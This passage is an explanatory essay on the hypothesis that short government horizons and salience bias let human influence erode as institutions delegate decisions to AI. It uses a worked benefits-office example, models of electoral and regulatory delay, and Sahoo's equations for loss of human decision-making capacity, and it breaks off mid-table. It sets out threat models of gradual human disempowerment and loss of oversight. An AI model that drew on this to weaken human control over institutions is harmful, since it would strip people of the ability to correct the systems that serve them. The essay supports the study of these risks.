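# Policy myopia and gradual disempowerment: whether short governance horizons let human influence erode under AI

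## The claim and the ideas behind it

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people will lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces the human work and judgement that institutions now depend on. The loss could become permanent even if no AI system seizes power and no one intends it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) named the hypothesis and made the main argument for it. Policy myopia, an older idea from the study of government, is the tendency of governments to neglect large harms that are distant or hard to see. Together, the two ideas imply that governments will fail to stop the erosion of human influence because it is the kind of harm they overlook.

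In an invented example, a benefits office decides 50,000 disability claims a year. It buys an AI system that reads each file and recommends a decision, which a caseworker must sign. Caseworkers overrule the system in 15% of cases in the first year, 14% in the second, 12% in the third and 2% by the tenth. Parliament has passed no new law, and the caseworkers have the same authority as before, but they now overrule the system in 1,000 claims a year, down from 7,500. The office has in practice delegated most of its decisions to the AI system, even though caseworkers still sign them.

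The manager never has a good reason to step in. In year four she compares her figures with those of year three. Overrulings are down a little, claimants wait less and appeals have not risen. This could be because the system has improved or because caseworkers have stopped reading the files. To find out, she would have to pay people to work through a sample of claims unaided and let the queue slow down, for a benefit she cannot promise. Her successor in year five faces the same choice with slightly fewer people who could do the work, because the office has not replaced the experienced caseworkers who retired. By year ten, a minister who suspects that the system mishandles some illness has hardly anyone left to ask. The office has lost much of its institutional capacity (the staff, skill, time and authority to question and change a decision) without anyone deciding to give it up.

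A minister with one such office can fix the problem by borrowing staff from elsewhere and training more. The hypothesis is about what happens when most offices, firms and newsrooms go the same way at once. Then there are no skilled staff to borrow and, more importantly, institutions may be able to do without people altogether.

### Why institutions serve people, and how that could end

AI researchers usually use "alignment" to mean that a single AI system does what people want. Kulveit and colleagues extend the term to whole societies, calling an economy or a state aligned to the degree that it satisfies human preferences. Some of this alignment is explicit, produced by deliberate acts such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The rest is implicit and arises because institutions need people. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep them educated, healthy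 and reasonably cooperative, whether or not it cares about them. A firm that needs workers has to pay them, and their wages let them buy what they want. Kulveit and colleagues think most alignment comes from this need for people, and that its importance is underrated because no one has ever seen a society without it.

Their argument runs through six claims:

1. Today's economies, cultures and states are fairly well aligned with what people want, though nothing guarantees this.
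2. Both explicit acts and the institutions' reliance on human labour and thought maintain that alignment.
3. If institutions rely less on human labour and thought, both supports weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Economy, culture and state depend on one another, so misalignment in one can worsen it in the others.
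6. If all of them drift far enough together, people will become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, which would be an existential catastrophe.

The economy is the clearest example. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP) in the United States, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century, so people account for most of both production and demand. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left people free to move into more complex work. AI may compete with them across nearly all cognitive work, in which case most people would no longer get their purchasing power from wages. Firms would have reason to switch to AI because rivals that automate will undercut them, because they can copy software but have to train each new employee, and because human labour is subject to payroll taxes and safety rules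 that largely don't apply to AI. People and firms also stop investing in skills they expect machines to have soon, which makes the machines more necessary when they arrive.

So far, only humans have carried ideas and customs. A practice that ruined the communities that followed it tended to disappear with them, which roughly limited how harmful a culture could become. AI systems that write, recommend and converse could keep an idea in circulation without human carriers, which would remove that limit.

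States need people to provide revenue, to serve as soldiers and police, and to work as officials, who use discretion and can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live mainly on outside income such as oil revenue. Citizens take less part in politics when their government does not need to tax them, and the government can use its wealth to keep the elite and the army loyal. A state that drew its revenue from AI profits would be in a similar position. Kulveit repeated the comparison in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, adding that states which do not need their citizens are less likely to be democratic.

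The analogy with oil states can both overstate and understate the risk. Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so outside income need not undo existing institutions. But even the richest oil state needs people to staff its ministries and army. A government with automated security forces would be free of that need, and no such government has existed.

In all three domains, Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes of different severity, relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth or even grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. GDP rises, crime may fall and public services may improve. For culture, they suggest a parallel with many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. In absolute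 disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-driven activity outbids them for land, energy and raw materials. Relative disempowerment is harder for a government to act on, because most of the figures it watches would be improving.

The three domains can hold one another in check, as when the state regulates the market or public opinion restrains the state, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same channels can also carry harmful influence. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades turning economic power into favourable policy and favourable attitudes. Fixing a problem in one domain can also create one in another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the state supports everyone from taxes on AI profits. Citizens have an income, but their hold on the state is weaker because they depend on its payments and it no longer depends on their taxes. A strong state that polices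 AI-made culture on the public's behalf would raise the same difficulty, because it would gain power over what citizens read and hear.

The argument rests on mechanisms and historical parallels, and its opening claim is disputed. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether institutions are "fairly aligned" to begin with. It cites the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who studied 1,779 policy issues in the United States between 1981 and 2002. They found that when a majority of citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost. This objection weakens the argument's starting point more than its direction. Kulveit and colleagues need only some existing alignment that AI could weaken, and they say in a footnote that they claim nothing stronger. But if public influence was already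 low, a later decline would be harder to attribute to AI, and the institutions that ought to correct it would already be poorly placed to do so.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could lead to human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event. The standard example is a superintelligent system that takes over the world's resources to make paperclips. An accumulative risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society's resilience over time, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

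On the decisive route, a single superintelligent system causes the trouble and can reach nearly every part of the world's infrastructure, and events accelerate in one direction. On the accumulative route, many ordinary AI systems cause local trouble that spreads through particular clusters of institutions, and separate disruptions then amplify one another. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, set in 2040, years of AI-made disinformation, insecure household devices, mass surveillance and job losses have left institutions fragile. A cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents, financial markets crash, and a public that no longer trusts official information cannot coordinate a response.

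She also argues that decisive risk needs central control, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, while accumulative risk needs a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for dangers to the whole financial system. A government could therefore be well prepared for a rogue superintelligence but have nobody assigned to notice risks that accumulate slowly.

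Gradual disempowerment resembles the accumulative route, and Kulveit and colleagues cite Kasirzadeh among their predecessors, but her account ends in a disaster that everyone can see. That disaster comes too late to be a useful warning, although the breaches and outages before it might alarm a government in time. The relative form of disempowerment requires no visible failure. Institutions keep working, perhaps better than before, while responding less and less to the people they were built for. A theory of political neglect has more to explain in Kasirzadeh's case, where governments would have to ignore repeated visible failures, than in a case where there is little for them to see.

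### What policy myopia means

Most definitions of policy myopia are about time. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Policy Myopia as a Source of Policy Failure*, a short policy brief, equates it with short-term decision-making that puts immediate gains before long-term sustainability. Risk and Regulation's *Enhancing policy farsightedness* treats "political myopia" as another name for short-termism. But governments also miss present harms because those harms are dull or scattered, and this is often called myopia too. The two failings are better treated separately. A government has a short horizon if it gives little or no weight to effects after a set time, such as the next election, and a salience bias if it attends to what is vivid and visible, regardless of the consequences or when they occur.

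A numerical example shows how each failing affects a slow harm. Suppose the AI system in the benefits office wrongly refuses 10 people in its first year, 20 in its second, and so on up to 200 in its twentieth, for a total of 2,100. A government that looks four years ahead counts the first 100, less than 5% of the total. If the 2,100 refusals were spread evenly over the twenty years, it would count 420. With a short horizon, a government therefore counts far less of a growing harm than of a steady one of the same total size. If it also has a salience bias and notices only one wrongful refusal in ten, it counts just 10 in the growing case.

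The two problems have different remedies. Complete statistics would bring the count back up only to 100, because a government that does not care about year fifteen will not care about good data on it. A longer horizon without the statistics would give 210. The government would see the whole harm only with both. To lengthen horizons, reformers propose commitment devices, rules or bodies that make it harder for a later government to abandon a long-term policy. Measurement and publicity address salience bias by attaching to a slow change a number that someone has to explain. Kulveit and colleagues want indicators of human influence partly for this reason.

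Jay Chooi, who runs a company that tracks robotics capabilities, told CBS News that many people talk about rogue AI hacking into data centres, but that the idea that AI could take over simply by automating everything has not reached the mainstream. Both dangers lie in the future, so a short horizon cannot explain why rogue AI gets more attention. Salience bias can explain it, because a machine revolt is easier to picture than a decline in how often people overrule AI recommendations.

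### Four links that evidence can test

The claim that policy myopia will let gradual disempowerment happen depends on four linked premises, all of which must be true.

The first link in the argument is that the harm is slow and cumulative. Kulveit and colleagues use "gradual" to mean that no sudden leap in capabilities is necessary, so the process could still be rapid. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that ends in extinction, with most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. A decade is two or three electoral terms, so at that speed much of the damage would fall within the horizon of governments already in office. Widespread job losses would also be hard to overlook. Myopia would therefore explain less than it would if the change took several decades or if prosperity concealed it.

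The second link is that governments neglect harms of this kind. The article in Risk and Regulation reports evidence that they often give long-term issues too little attention, and describes the habit as widespread and enduring. But governments sometimes act early, as in 1987, when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer, long before most of the expected damage had occurred. The useful question is which slow harms governments act on, which they neglect, and which group the loss of human influence more closely resembles.

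The third link, that the neglect comes from myopia, is the most contested. Kulveit and colleagues give a different explanation for why people would not notice the process and coordinate to stop it. They argue that companies made richer by automation will use their wealth to shape policy and opinion, and that anyone who holds back will lose ground to those who do not. CBS News illustrates the second point with an imaginary hammer manufacturer. Its owner knows her workers and wants to keep them, but a competitor has bought robots and customers want the cheapest hammer. She must automate or close, even though she can see where this leads. States that compete in military and economic power may be in the same position, so Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mainly as stopgaps unless many countries adopt them together.

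The two explanations make different predictions. If myopia is the cause, governments with longer horizons, or with independent bodies responsible for looking ahead, should restrain delegation more than others do. If competition is the cause, those governments should do no better, and restraint should depend on whether rivals have accepted the same limits. In practice the causes may be hard to separate. In *Carbon lock-in due to policy myopia*, Sharif and Sun (2026) studied three decades of energy policy in Pakistan. They argue that short-term, crisis-driven decisions first committed the country to carbon-intensive power plants, and that interest groups and institutional dynamics then reinforced the commitment. If AI policy follows that pattern, myopia would matter most at the beginning, and correcting it later would achieve little.

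The last link is that by the time governments act, it is too late. This requires lock-in, a situation that ordinary politics can no longer reverse. Pakistan's power plants and the benefits office are mild cases. A determined government could replace the plants at great expense, and the minister could still train new caseworkers if she were willing to pay for it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a more severe case. Past regimes, however brutal, needed human cooperation and eventually failed if they could not meet basic human needs. Once institutions no longer need people, strikes, tax revolts and refusals to serve lose their force, and citizens cannot make a government fund the repair. The reasoning is coherent, but nobody has observed such a state or knows how much delegation it would take to reach it. Kasirzadeh's account also depends on critical thresholds, and she leaves the question of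 where they lie to further research.

The claim has a weak and a strong version, and the strong one needs more evidence. In the weak version, myopia delays governments that also face competition, lobbying and uncertainty about what AI will do. In the strong version, myopia is the main mechanism by which humans lose influence, and governments free of it would largely prevent that loss. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) takes the strong position, with salience bias rather than a short horizon as the driving force. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is compatible with the weak version but hard to reconcile with the strong one.

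The strong version is the more hopeful of the two, although its proponents rarely present it that way. It places the problem in each country's own institutions, where a parliament could in principle change budgets, terms of office and reporting duties without waiting for anyone else. On the weak version, even a government that planned for the long term would have to persuade its rivals to give up the same gains, while the companies that profit from delegation grew more influential at home.

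## Why elected governments and regulators postpone slow harms

Longer terms of office would reduce delay only if short terms cause it. Economists and political scientists have proposed several other causes. In some of their models, governments do too little even though the public reasons correctly and looks ahead. The models make different assumptions and imply different remedies.

### A worked example

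Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit now and prevents harm worth 0.02 units in the first year, 0.04 in the second and 0.02t in year t. The safeguard might be a requirement that the benefits office described earlier keep enough trained caseworkers to decide a sample of claims without the AI system. Whether it looks worthwhile depends on how many years of avoided harm the government counts.

| Years the government counts | Benefit, against a cost of 1 |
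|---|---|
| First 4 | 0.20 |
| First 8 | 0.72 |
| First 10 | 1.10 |
| All 30 | 9.30 |
| All 30, discounted at 5% a year | about 3.7 |

A government that looks ahead only one four-year term expects to recover a fifth of the safeguard's cost, so it refuses to fund it. Even a government certain of two terms would refuse. Both refuse because they ignore benefits that arrive after they leave office. Discounting, the ordinary practice of giving a benefit less weight for each year it lies in the future, would not lead them to refuse. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the safeguard is still worth more than three times its cost, and the rate would have to reach about 14.5% before the thirty-year benefit fell to the level of the cost.

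Most politicians look past the next election because they hope to win it. Suppose a minister counts only the years she is still in office and has an even chance of winning each election, held every four years. She would value the safeguard at about 1.01 and hardly care whether she bought it. With an 80% chance of winning each time, she would value it at about 3.75, close to the figure for a 5% discount rate. Insecure politicians therefore have much less reason to invest than secure ones, even if neither are impatient. The calculation optimistically assumes that the minister gets credit for preventing harm.

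### Elections and what voters can see

The theory of the political business cycle attributes short horizons to the way people vote. The American economist William Nordhaus put it into mathematical form in 1975, and Nordhaus (1989) later traced it to two "obvious facts of life": voters care about the economy and politicians care about power.

In a simplified version by Dubois (2016), in *Political Business Cycles 40 Years after Nordhaus*, output in each period is

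Y = Ȳ + γ(π − πᵉ)

where Ȳ is the normal level of output, π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected and γ is a positive constant. Output rises above normal only when inflation is higher than people expected. Voters dislike both inflation and lost output, and the government chooses inflation in two successive periods so as to minimise their discontent at an election held at the end of the second. The model makes two unflattering assumptions about voters. They expect inflation to be whatever it was last time, and by election day they have partly forgotten the first period.

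Under these conditions, the government's best plan can be to reduce inflation early, even though this causes a recession, and let it rise just before the election to increase output and jobs. The government disregards the high inflation that follows. Forgetful voters make this cycle possible in a wider range of conditions, but the equations can produce it even if voters forget nothing, because the government considers only what happens before the election. A safeguard whose benefits came only after the election would have no value to such a government. Nordhaus concluded in 1975 that a democracy whose voters judge parties on past performance would be "biased against future generations" (quoted in Jacobs 2008, *The Politics of When*).

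The evidence for the original model is weak. Dubois lists seven early studies of inflation and unemployment that support it and seven that do not. Critics also attacked its assumption about expectations, because people who foresee a burst of inflation before an election will not be surprised by it, and output rises only if they are. Kenneth Rogoff and Anne Sibert later rebuilt the theory with rational voters who learn only after a delay how competent their government is. The incumbent spends freely before the election to look competent and hides the damage for a while. In this version, short-termism comes from limits on what voters can observe rather than from forgetfulness. A safeguard that works does little to show anyone's competence, because the harm it prevents never happens.

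Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, apply similar reasoning to spending against natural disasters and climate change. The voters in their model are fully rational and know that incumbents spend less on prevention than would be best for voters. They still re-elect those incumbents at very high rates, and would punish one who spent more, because they don't know politicians' motives. A voter who sees a large prevention budget cannot easily tell whether it will prevent anything or is waste that benefits the politician.

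A simple example, much cruder than their model, shows how this can happen. Suppose 80 of 100 ministers are honest and ask for a large prevention budget only when the danger is serious, which it is for one in ten of them. The other 20 always ask for one to reward their friends. Voters then see 28 large requests, of which 20 are waste, so a voter who distrusts them all is right in about 71% of cases. Honest ministers learn that large requests lose them votes, so they hold back, and waste makes up an even larger share of the requests that remain.

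If governments underspend on prevention because voters can't judge the spending, longer terms would help little, while a trusted outsider who could vouch for it might help a good deal. The problem should be worse for the loss of human influence than for floods. A flood eventually tests a levee, and voters can then see whether the money was well spent. No comparable event tests whether a benefits office has kept enough people who can question its AI system. However, the prediction that voters will punish prevention spending is disputed. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* reports strong public support for prevention and for the candidates who pursue it.

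### Promises that a later government will not keep

A government can also serve the future badly even when it looks ahead correctly, understands the effects of its actions and shares the public's goals. Kydland and Prescott demonstrated this in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Stokey explains in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (2003) that the result was surprising because citizens have always complained about greedy rulers and conflicting interests, but this problem arises even in a society of identical households.

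One of Kydland and Prescott's examples is a flood plain where society would be better off if nobody built. The government announces that it will not pay for dams there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they know that once the houses are built, protecting them will be the sensible choice, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. Each decision is the best one available at the time, but the result is worse than if the government could not have changed its mind.

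The general argument needs only two periods. Let g₁ and g₂ be the government's policies, d₁ and d₂ the public's decisions, and S the welfare of society. Because people look ahead, d₁ depends on the policy they expect in period two. When that period arrives, d₁ is already in the past, and a government that simply does its best chooses g₂ so that

(∂S/∂d₂)(∂d₂/∂g₂) + ∂S/∂g₂ = 0.

The best plan, seen from the start, sets a longer sum to zero. It adds the term

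(∂d₁/∂g₂)[∂S/∂d₁ + (∂S/∂d₂)(∂d₂/∂d₁)],

which is the effect of tomorrow's policy on welfare by way of what people do today. In the flood plain, this is the value of the houses that nobody builds because nobody expects a dam. A government deciding in period two has no reason to include the term, since it can no longer affect d₁. The two policies coincide only if expectations do not influence today's decisions or if those decisions make no difference to welfare. The public does not need perfect foresight for the problem to arise. Some idea of how the government will react is enough.

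Delegation to AI could follow the same course. Suppose a government announces that in ten years it will withdraw the licence of any hospital that cannot diagnose patients when its AI system is down. Keeping enough doctors practised at diagnosis is expensive, and hospital managers suspect that many competitors will not do it. If half the country's hospitals fail the test, the government will have to choose between closing them and granting exemptions. It will grant exemptions, and because the managers know this, they let their doctors' diagnostic skills lapse. Kydland and Prescott write that the failure in cases like this is "not due to myopia". It occurs because nothing makes later policymakers take account of how their choices shaped earlier expectations.

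As a commitment device, they recommend simple rules, so that everyone notices when a government departs from them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in an emergency. Congress might, for example, legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. Legally independent central banks are the best-known application. A rule for AI would be harder to write than one for inflation, because inflation means much the same thing from one decade to the next, while a test of whether people can still do without an AI system may be out of date in a few years. *Governing for the Future* (Boston 2014), a lecture by a New Zealand scholar of public policy, cautions more generally that even far-sighted leaders cannot bind their successors to govern well.

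### When governments do invest in the future

Governments sometimes impose costs now for benefits decades away. Jacobs (2011), in *Governing for the Long Term*, examined the history of pension policy in four countries and found three conditions that such long-term policies must meet.

- **Electoral risk.** Politicians need some protection from voters who feel the cost and pay little attention to the benefit.
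- **Prediction.** The effects of a long-term policy are complex, and someone has to be confident of them. Boston describes the condition as general agreement among political elites that the policy will pay off and is unlikely to fail.
- **Organised interests.** The groups that bear the cost must find the investment more attractive than their alternatives. Jacobs calls this a problem of institutional capacity, although he means the way institutions shape bargaining between groups and not the staff and skill of an office.

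In his 2008 article, Jacobs compares how Britain and the United States prepared their pension systems for an ageing population. Margaret Thatcher had a huge parliamentary majority and a divided opposition. Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan were first-term presidents with low to middling poll numbers, and they needed to get their reforms through a Congress where power was widely dispersed. If a short electoral horizon were the main obstacle to investing, Thatcher should have been the one to invest, rather than Carter and Reagan.

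The American pension reforms imposed large costs early, while Britain's postponed most of them. The 1977 American reform included what was then the country's largest peacetime tax increase, costing over 0.4% of GDP a year in its first four years. Forecasters expected it to keep contributions level until 2029. The 1983 reform took more than another half a point of GDP through 1989 and was projected to keep the system solvent until 2060. Britain's 1986 reform cut the earnings-related state pension, so future pensioners bore the loss and almost nobody paid more in the meantime. The cuts were phased in so slowly that they would take full effect only in 2010, and they would roughly halve spending on that pension by 2033.

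Jacobs's explanation starts from organised interests, such as employers' federations and trade unions. They follow policy closely and have no reason to ignore what happens after the next election, so they can make a distant problem matter to a politician today. But a group facing a long-term cost would still prefer to push it onto somebody else, which Jacobs calls delayed redistribution, and will accept an investment only when it cannot. In a centralised system like Britain's, a group with allies in government may be able to shift the burden without much resistance. In the United States, the potential losers could block such a move at many points, so paying for a solution became the best option left.

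Jacobs's account suggests that making politicians more secure may not cure policy myopia. He argues that electoral safety is necessary but only gives a government room to choose, and that a secure government may use that room to impose costs on people who cannot resist. He tests the idea on a few episodes in one field, where actuaries can forecast costs with some confidence, so it may not apply everywhere. *Institutions, climate change, and the foundations of long-term policymaking* offers related evidence from climate policy in high-income democracies. It finds that proportional electoral rules help by making politicians safer in office, that regular bargaining between industry and the state helps by compensating the losers, and that each reinforces the other.

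Safeguards against the loss of human influence would struggle at all three hurdles. Their costs are immediate, and there is nothing like an actuarial forecast of their benefits. Firms and agencies that gain from delegating decisions to AI are much better organised than the people who will need a human decision in twenty years. Unions and professional bodies have a motive to look ahead, and in Jacobs's theory opponents like these force others to invest instead of shifting the burden. But if AI reduces employers' need for their members' work, it will also weaken these groups, which are the best placed to demand a safeguard.

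### Why regulators act late

Regulatory officials do not stand for election, but they also work to short timetables. *Public Policy Models in Deep Time* (Barke and Gurley, 2014) describes policy as moving in budget and electoral phases of one, two and four years. An agency that bought the safeguard in the worked example would spend 1 from this year's budget and could report a saving of 0.02 by the end of the year. Even that saving might not appear in the agency's own accounts, because people wrongly refused a benefit tend to turn up later at hospitals, courts and housing offices. A 2010 report by the National Research Council and the National Academy of Public Administration, quoted by Boston, found that the US federal budget process gave too little weight to future generations.

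Staff turnover further shortens the period officials consider. In the benefits office, an official who left after three years would see overrulings fall only slightly, and could reasonably attribute this to better software. Governments may also deliberately let expertise decline. Clark and Patty (2020), in *Why Are Pandemics Ideological?*, start from the observation that an agency often cannot build and keep a skilled staff unless it gives them some discretion over policy. An elected government that wants to carry out its programme may dislike that discretion and accept a loss of expertise, which it will regret only if a disaster occurs. An AI system that applies the minister's criteria uniformly would make this trade more tempting, because daily work would continue after the experts had left.

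A regulator usually has to show that there is a harm before it can start making a rule, and making the rule takes time. Suppose the agency that oversees the benefits office will begin work on a rule once it has confirmed 100 wrongful refusals, and then needs five years for evidence, consultation, drafting and legal challenges. As in the earlier example, refusals grow by 10 a year. If the agency finds every case, it reaches 100 at the end of year four and has a rule in force at the end of year nine, after 450 refusals. If it finds one case in ten, it does not reach 100 until year fourteen, and the rule takes effect at the end of year nineteen, after 1,900 of the 2,100 refusals.

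An auditor could find only one case in ten without being negligent. Among 50,000 claims, the first year's 10 wrongful refusals amount to one in 5,000, so an auditor who checked 1,000 files would find an average of 0.2 errors. In the fifth year, with 50 wrongful refusals, the auditor would have a better than one in three chance of finding none. By the twentieth year the average would be four, which would cause concern but might not be enough evidence for a rule to survive a determined legal challenge. The demand for proof protects firms and the public from arbitrary rules, and most people would want to keep it in some form. But when a harm starts small, this demand ensures that the rule comes after much of the damage.

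The Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge, describes the same difficulty for technology in general. A technology is easiest to change when it is new, before anyone knows its effects. By the time the effects are clear, people have built so much around it that changing it is expensive. In its first year with the AI system, the benefits office could have required in the contract that caseworkers decide one claim in fifty unaided. That would have cost little, but nobody could have shown that it was necessary. Ten years later an inspector might be able to show that it was, but by then the office would have almost no one left who could decide claims unaided.

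A regulator can ease both sides of the dilemma. It can learn sooner by paying for a trial in a few offices and comparing them with others. It can also keep later changes easy by requiring, for example, that contracts let customers leave and that staff stay in practice. But these measures cost money before there is proof of harm, so they meet the same resistance as the safeguard itself.

### Attention to slow problems

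These models largely leave out how a problem gets onto the agenda. Politicians and officials have limited time, and slow harms compete for it with events that need an immediate response. Jacobs notes that a dramatic event, such as a policy failure or a natural disaster, can make it far easier for politicians to justify the cost of dealing with a distant threat. That cost is harder to justify when a harm produces no such event.

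Even a dramatic event may not hold public attention long enough for a problem to be solved. The economist Anthony Downs, whose earlier work on office-seeking politicians prepared the way for Nordhaus, described an "issue-attention cycle". The public discovers a problem with alarm, becomes enthusiastic about solving it, and then loses interest as people realise what a solution would require, though the problem may be no smaller than before. If a scandal over wrongly refused claims drew this kind of attention to AI decisions, a government would have a short time to pass a law, and the agency that enforced it would need money for years after the interest had gone.

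The political scientists Arjen Boin, Magnus Ekengren and Mark Rhinard use the term "creeping crisis" for a threat that builds up over a long time, gives some warning through smaller incidents, and never receives a full response. The term fits Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario better than it fits relative disempowerment, which may produce no such incidents. A government can also respond to each incident without addressing the underlying threat. For example, a minister can compensate the claimants in a scandal, replace the software and declare the matter closed while the office keeps losing the people who could have caught the mistake.

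Salience bias can delay action even when a minister expects to be in office for twenty years. She would buy the safeguard in the worked example if she knew the figures, but she may never ask for them in a creeping crisis, because slow harms attract little attention.

### When waiting is reasonable

Delay can also be the right decision. A government that waits will learn more about what AI systems do to institutions and which safeguards work, and its successors may be richer. A rule made too early can protect against the wrong danger, and the money it costs could have gone to people in need now. Boston accepts that reasonable people disagree about how to share burdens over time and what discount rate to use. He suggests, as one possible standard, that governments fail when they neglect harms that are clearly foreseeable, serious and avoidable at an affordable cost. Gradual disempowerment would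 be serious, but people still dispute whether it is clearly foreseeable.

The worked example shows how waiting can be better than acting now. Suppose there is an even chance that the growing harm is real; otherwise there is no harm. If the government buys the safeguard now, its expected gain is half of 9.30, less the cost of 1, or 3.65. Suppose instead that it waits five years and by then knows whether the harm is real. If it is, the government has already suffered 0.30 of harm, but can still buy the safeguard and avoid the remaining 9.00, for a net gain of 8.00. If it is not, the government spends nothing. The expected gain from waiting is therefore half of 8.00, or 4.00. Discounting at 5% a year widens the advantage of waiting, with an expected gain of 1.32 compared with 0.84 for buying now.

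The result depends on three assumptions in the example. One is that the government learns something while it waits. If it learns nothing in five years and then buys the safeguard, it can expect only 3.50, which is less than if it had not waited. This could happen in the benefits office, where five more years of the ordinary figures would not resolve the uncertainty. Waiting yields knowledge only if somebody pays for the right measurements in the meantime.

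Another assumption is that the safeguard costs the same later. If it cost more than 1.7 in year five, acting now would have been better, without discounting. Retaining experienced caseworkers costs less than rebuilding a profession after its teachers have retired, so a price rise of that size is quite possible.

The last assumption is that the safeguard will still be available. Without discounting, acting now is the better choice if the chance that it will be unavailable exceeds about 9%. At a discount rate of 5%, the threshold is about 36%. Lock-in defeats the case for waiting, because that case assumes that later generations will be able to act on what they learn. If people have by then lost the means to make institutions respond to them, their better knowledge will be of little use. Nobody has a sound estimate of how likely that is within five years or within thirty, and people who disagree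 about delay are often disagreeing about this probability.

Safeguards can also cause irreversible losses. A ban that keeps a good diagnostic system out of hospitals for ten years causes deaths that no later government can undo, and laws can be hard to repeal once some group profits from them. The possibility of lock-in is therefore a better argument for safeguards that a government can easily abandon than for safeguards in general. For example, if a minister keeps fifty caseworkers to preserve their skills and finds after five years that they were unnecessary, she can move them to other work within months. Replacing them may take years if she lets them go and later finds that she needed them.

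## A formal model in which short horizons cause disempowerment

The economic models of delay explain why a government might fail to prevent a harm that has some other cause. The strong version of the claim is that the neglect itself causes the harm. Sahoo makes this claim most fully in a March 2026 paper for a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The paper is about government after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work. Sahoo argues that policy myopia does damage even when every official behaves sensibly, and rejects the usual view that it is a fault in how governments divide their attention, which better information or budgeting could correct.

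### How the three mechanisms connect

Sahoo calls the starting point salience capture. AI systems choose, shorten and rank the information that officials and the public see. If their designers built them to hold attention, sudden and emotional events crowd out slow problems with larger consequences. An institution may know that preventing an economic collapse would do far more good than managing a visible wave of job losses, but still move money to the job losses because that wins support. Over time it stops asking which action would do the most good.

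This leads to a capacity cascade. Each crisis uses up emergency funds and the time of investigators and analysts. For example, managers keep reassigning an economist from forecasting financial risks to the latest emergency, until she leaves. After some decades the institution is good at reacting to disasters but employs nobody who understands them well enough to prevent them. Rebuilding that expertise would take money that is also needed for the next emergency and the AI systems. Sahoo argues that below some critical level of capacity, no rational institution would make the investment.

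The loss of expertise then allows value lock-in. An AI system that allocates resources needs an objective, which people write at a particular moment. In Sahoo's example, a system from 2026 gives too little weight to digital sentience or the welfare of people in the far future. By 2050 the public may think these things crucial. But changing the system would require staff who understand how it works and institutions that can still debate its aims, and the capacity cascade has removed both.

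The process reinforces itself because institutions with fixed objectives are less able to resist the next wave of outrage. Delegating decisions to AI speeds this up. When crises come quickly, human deliberation seems too slow, so officials delegate more and get less practice at making decisions themselves. Sahoo adds that a decision can look more legitimate coming from a system with a stated objective than from an official using her judgement. People may therefore trust AI most in fields too complex for anyone to check.

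The benefits office in the earlier example fits the end of this story better than the beginning. Its caseworkers lost their skills because the AI system was quick and the figures looked good, but the office didn't buy the system in response to outrage. Sahoo also writes that institutions remove human judgement because they treat it as a costly bottleneck, which is an argument about cost and competition more than about myopia. Outrage can even work against delegation, since a scandal over wrongly refused claims would put pressure on the minister to bring people back.

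### The equations and their results

Sahoo expresses the loss of capacity in one equation:

C(t+1) = C(t) × (1 − δD(t) − αu(t))

- C(t) is human decision-making capacity in year t, meaning the institution's ability to contest and change AI recommendations.
- D(t) is the degree of delegation, the share of decisions made without human deliberation. It runs from 0 to 1.
- δ is the fraction of capacity that the institution loses in a year if it delegates every decision.
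- u(t) is 1 if the remaining capacity goes unused that year and 0 if it does not.
- α is the extra fraction lost through disuse.

Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09, so an office that delegates everything and lets its staff fall out of practice loses 17% of its capacity each year. Its capacity halves in under four years and falls to about 16% of its starting level after ten. An office that delegates half its decisions and keeps its staff in practice loses 4% a year, and its capacity takes 17 years to halve.

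Another equation determines how much the institution delegates:

D(t) = f(S(t), 1/C(t))

S(t) measures how strongly AI systems amplify attention-grabbing events. Delegation increases when S(t) rises or capacity falls, so an institution that loses capacity delegates more, which reduces its capacity further.

In Sahoo's simulations, an institution without safeguards reaches the point of no return after 18±3 years. Standard safeguards extend this to 25±4 years. These safeguards include public registers where people can challenge AI recommendations, and minimum levels of attention for problems with large consequences. Protected budgets for prevention extend the time to 38±5 years, and only a full redesign of institutions delays the point of no return beyond the period that policymakers usually consider. Sahoo concludes that the standard safeguards delay the outcome without changing it, partly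 because they need skilled people just when such people are disappearing.

Sahoo also ran the model without safeguards at slower and faster rates of loss, and reported times ranging from 8 to 50 years. The last column below shows the result of the capacity equation at those times, assuming full delegation and disuse from the first year.

| Scenario | δ | α | Yearly loss | Reported years to irreversibility | Capacity left by then |
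|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.03 | 0.02 | 5% | 40–50 | 13% to 8% |
| Baseline | 0.08 | 0.09 | 17% | 15–20 | 6% to 2% |
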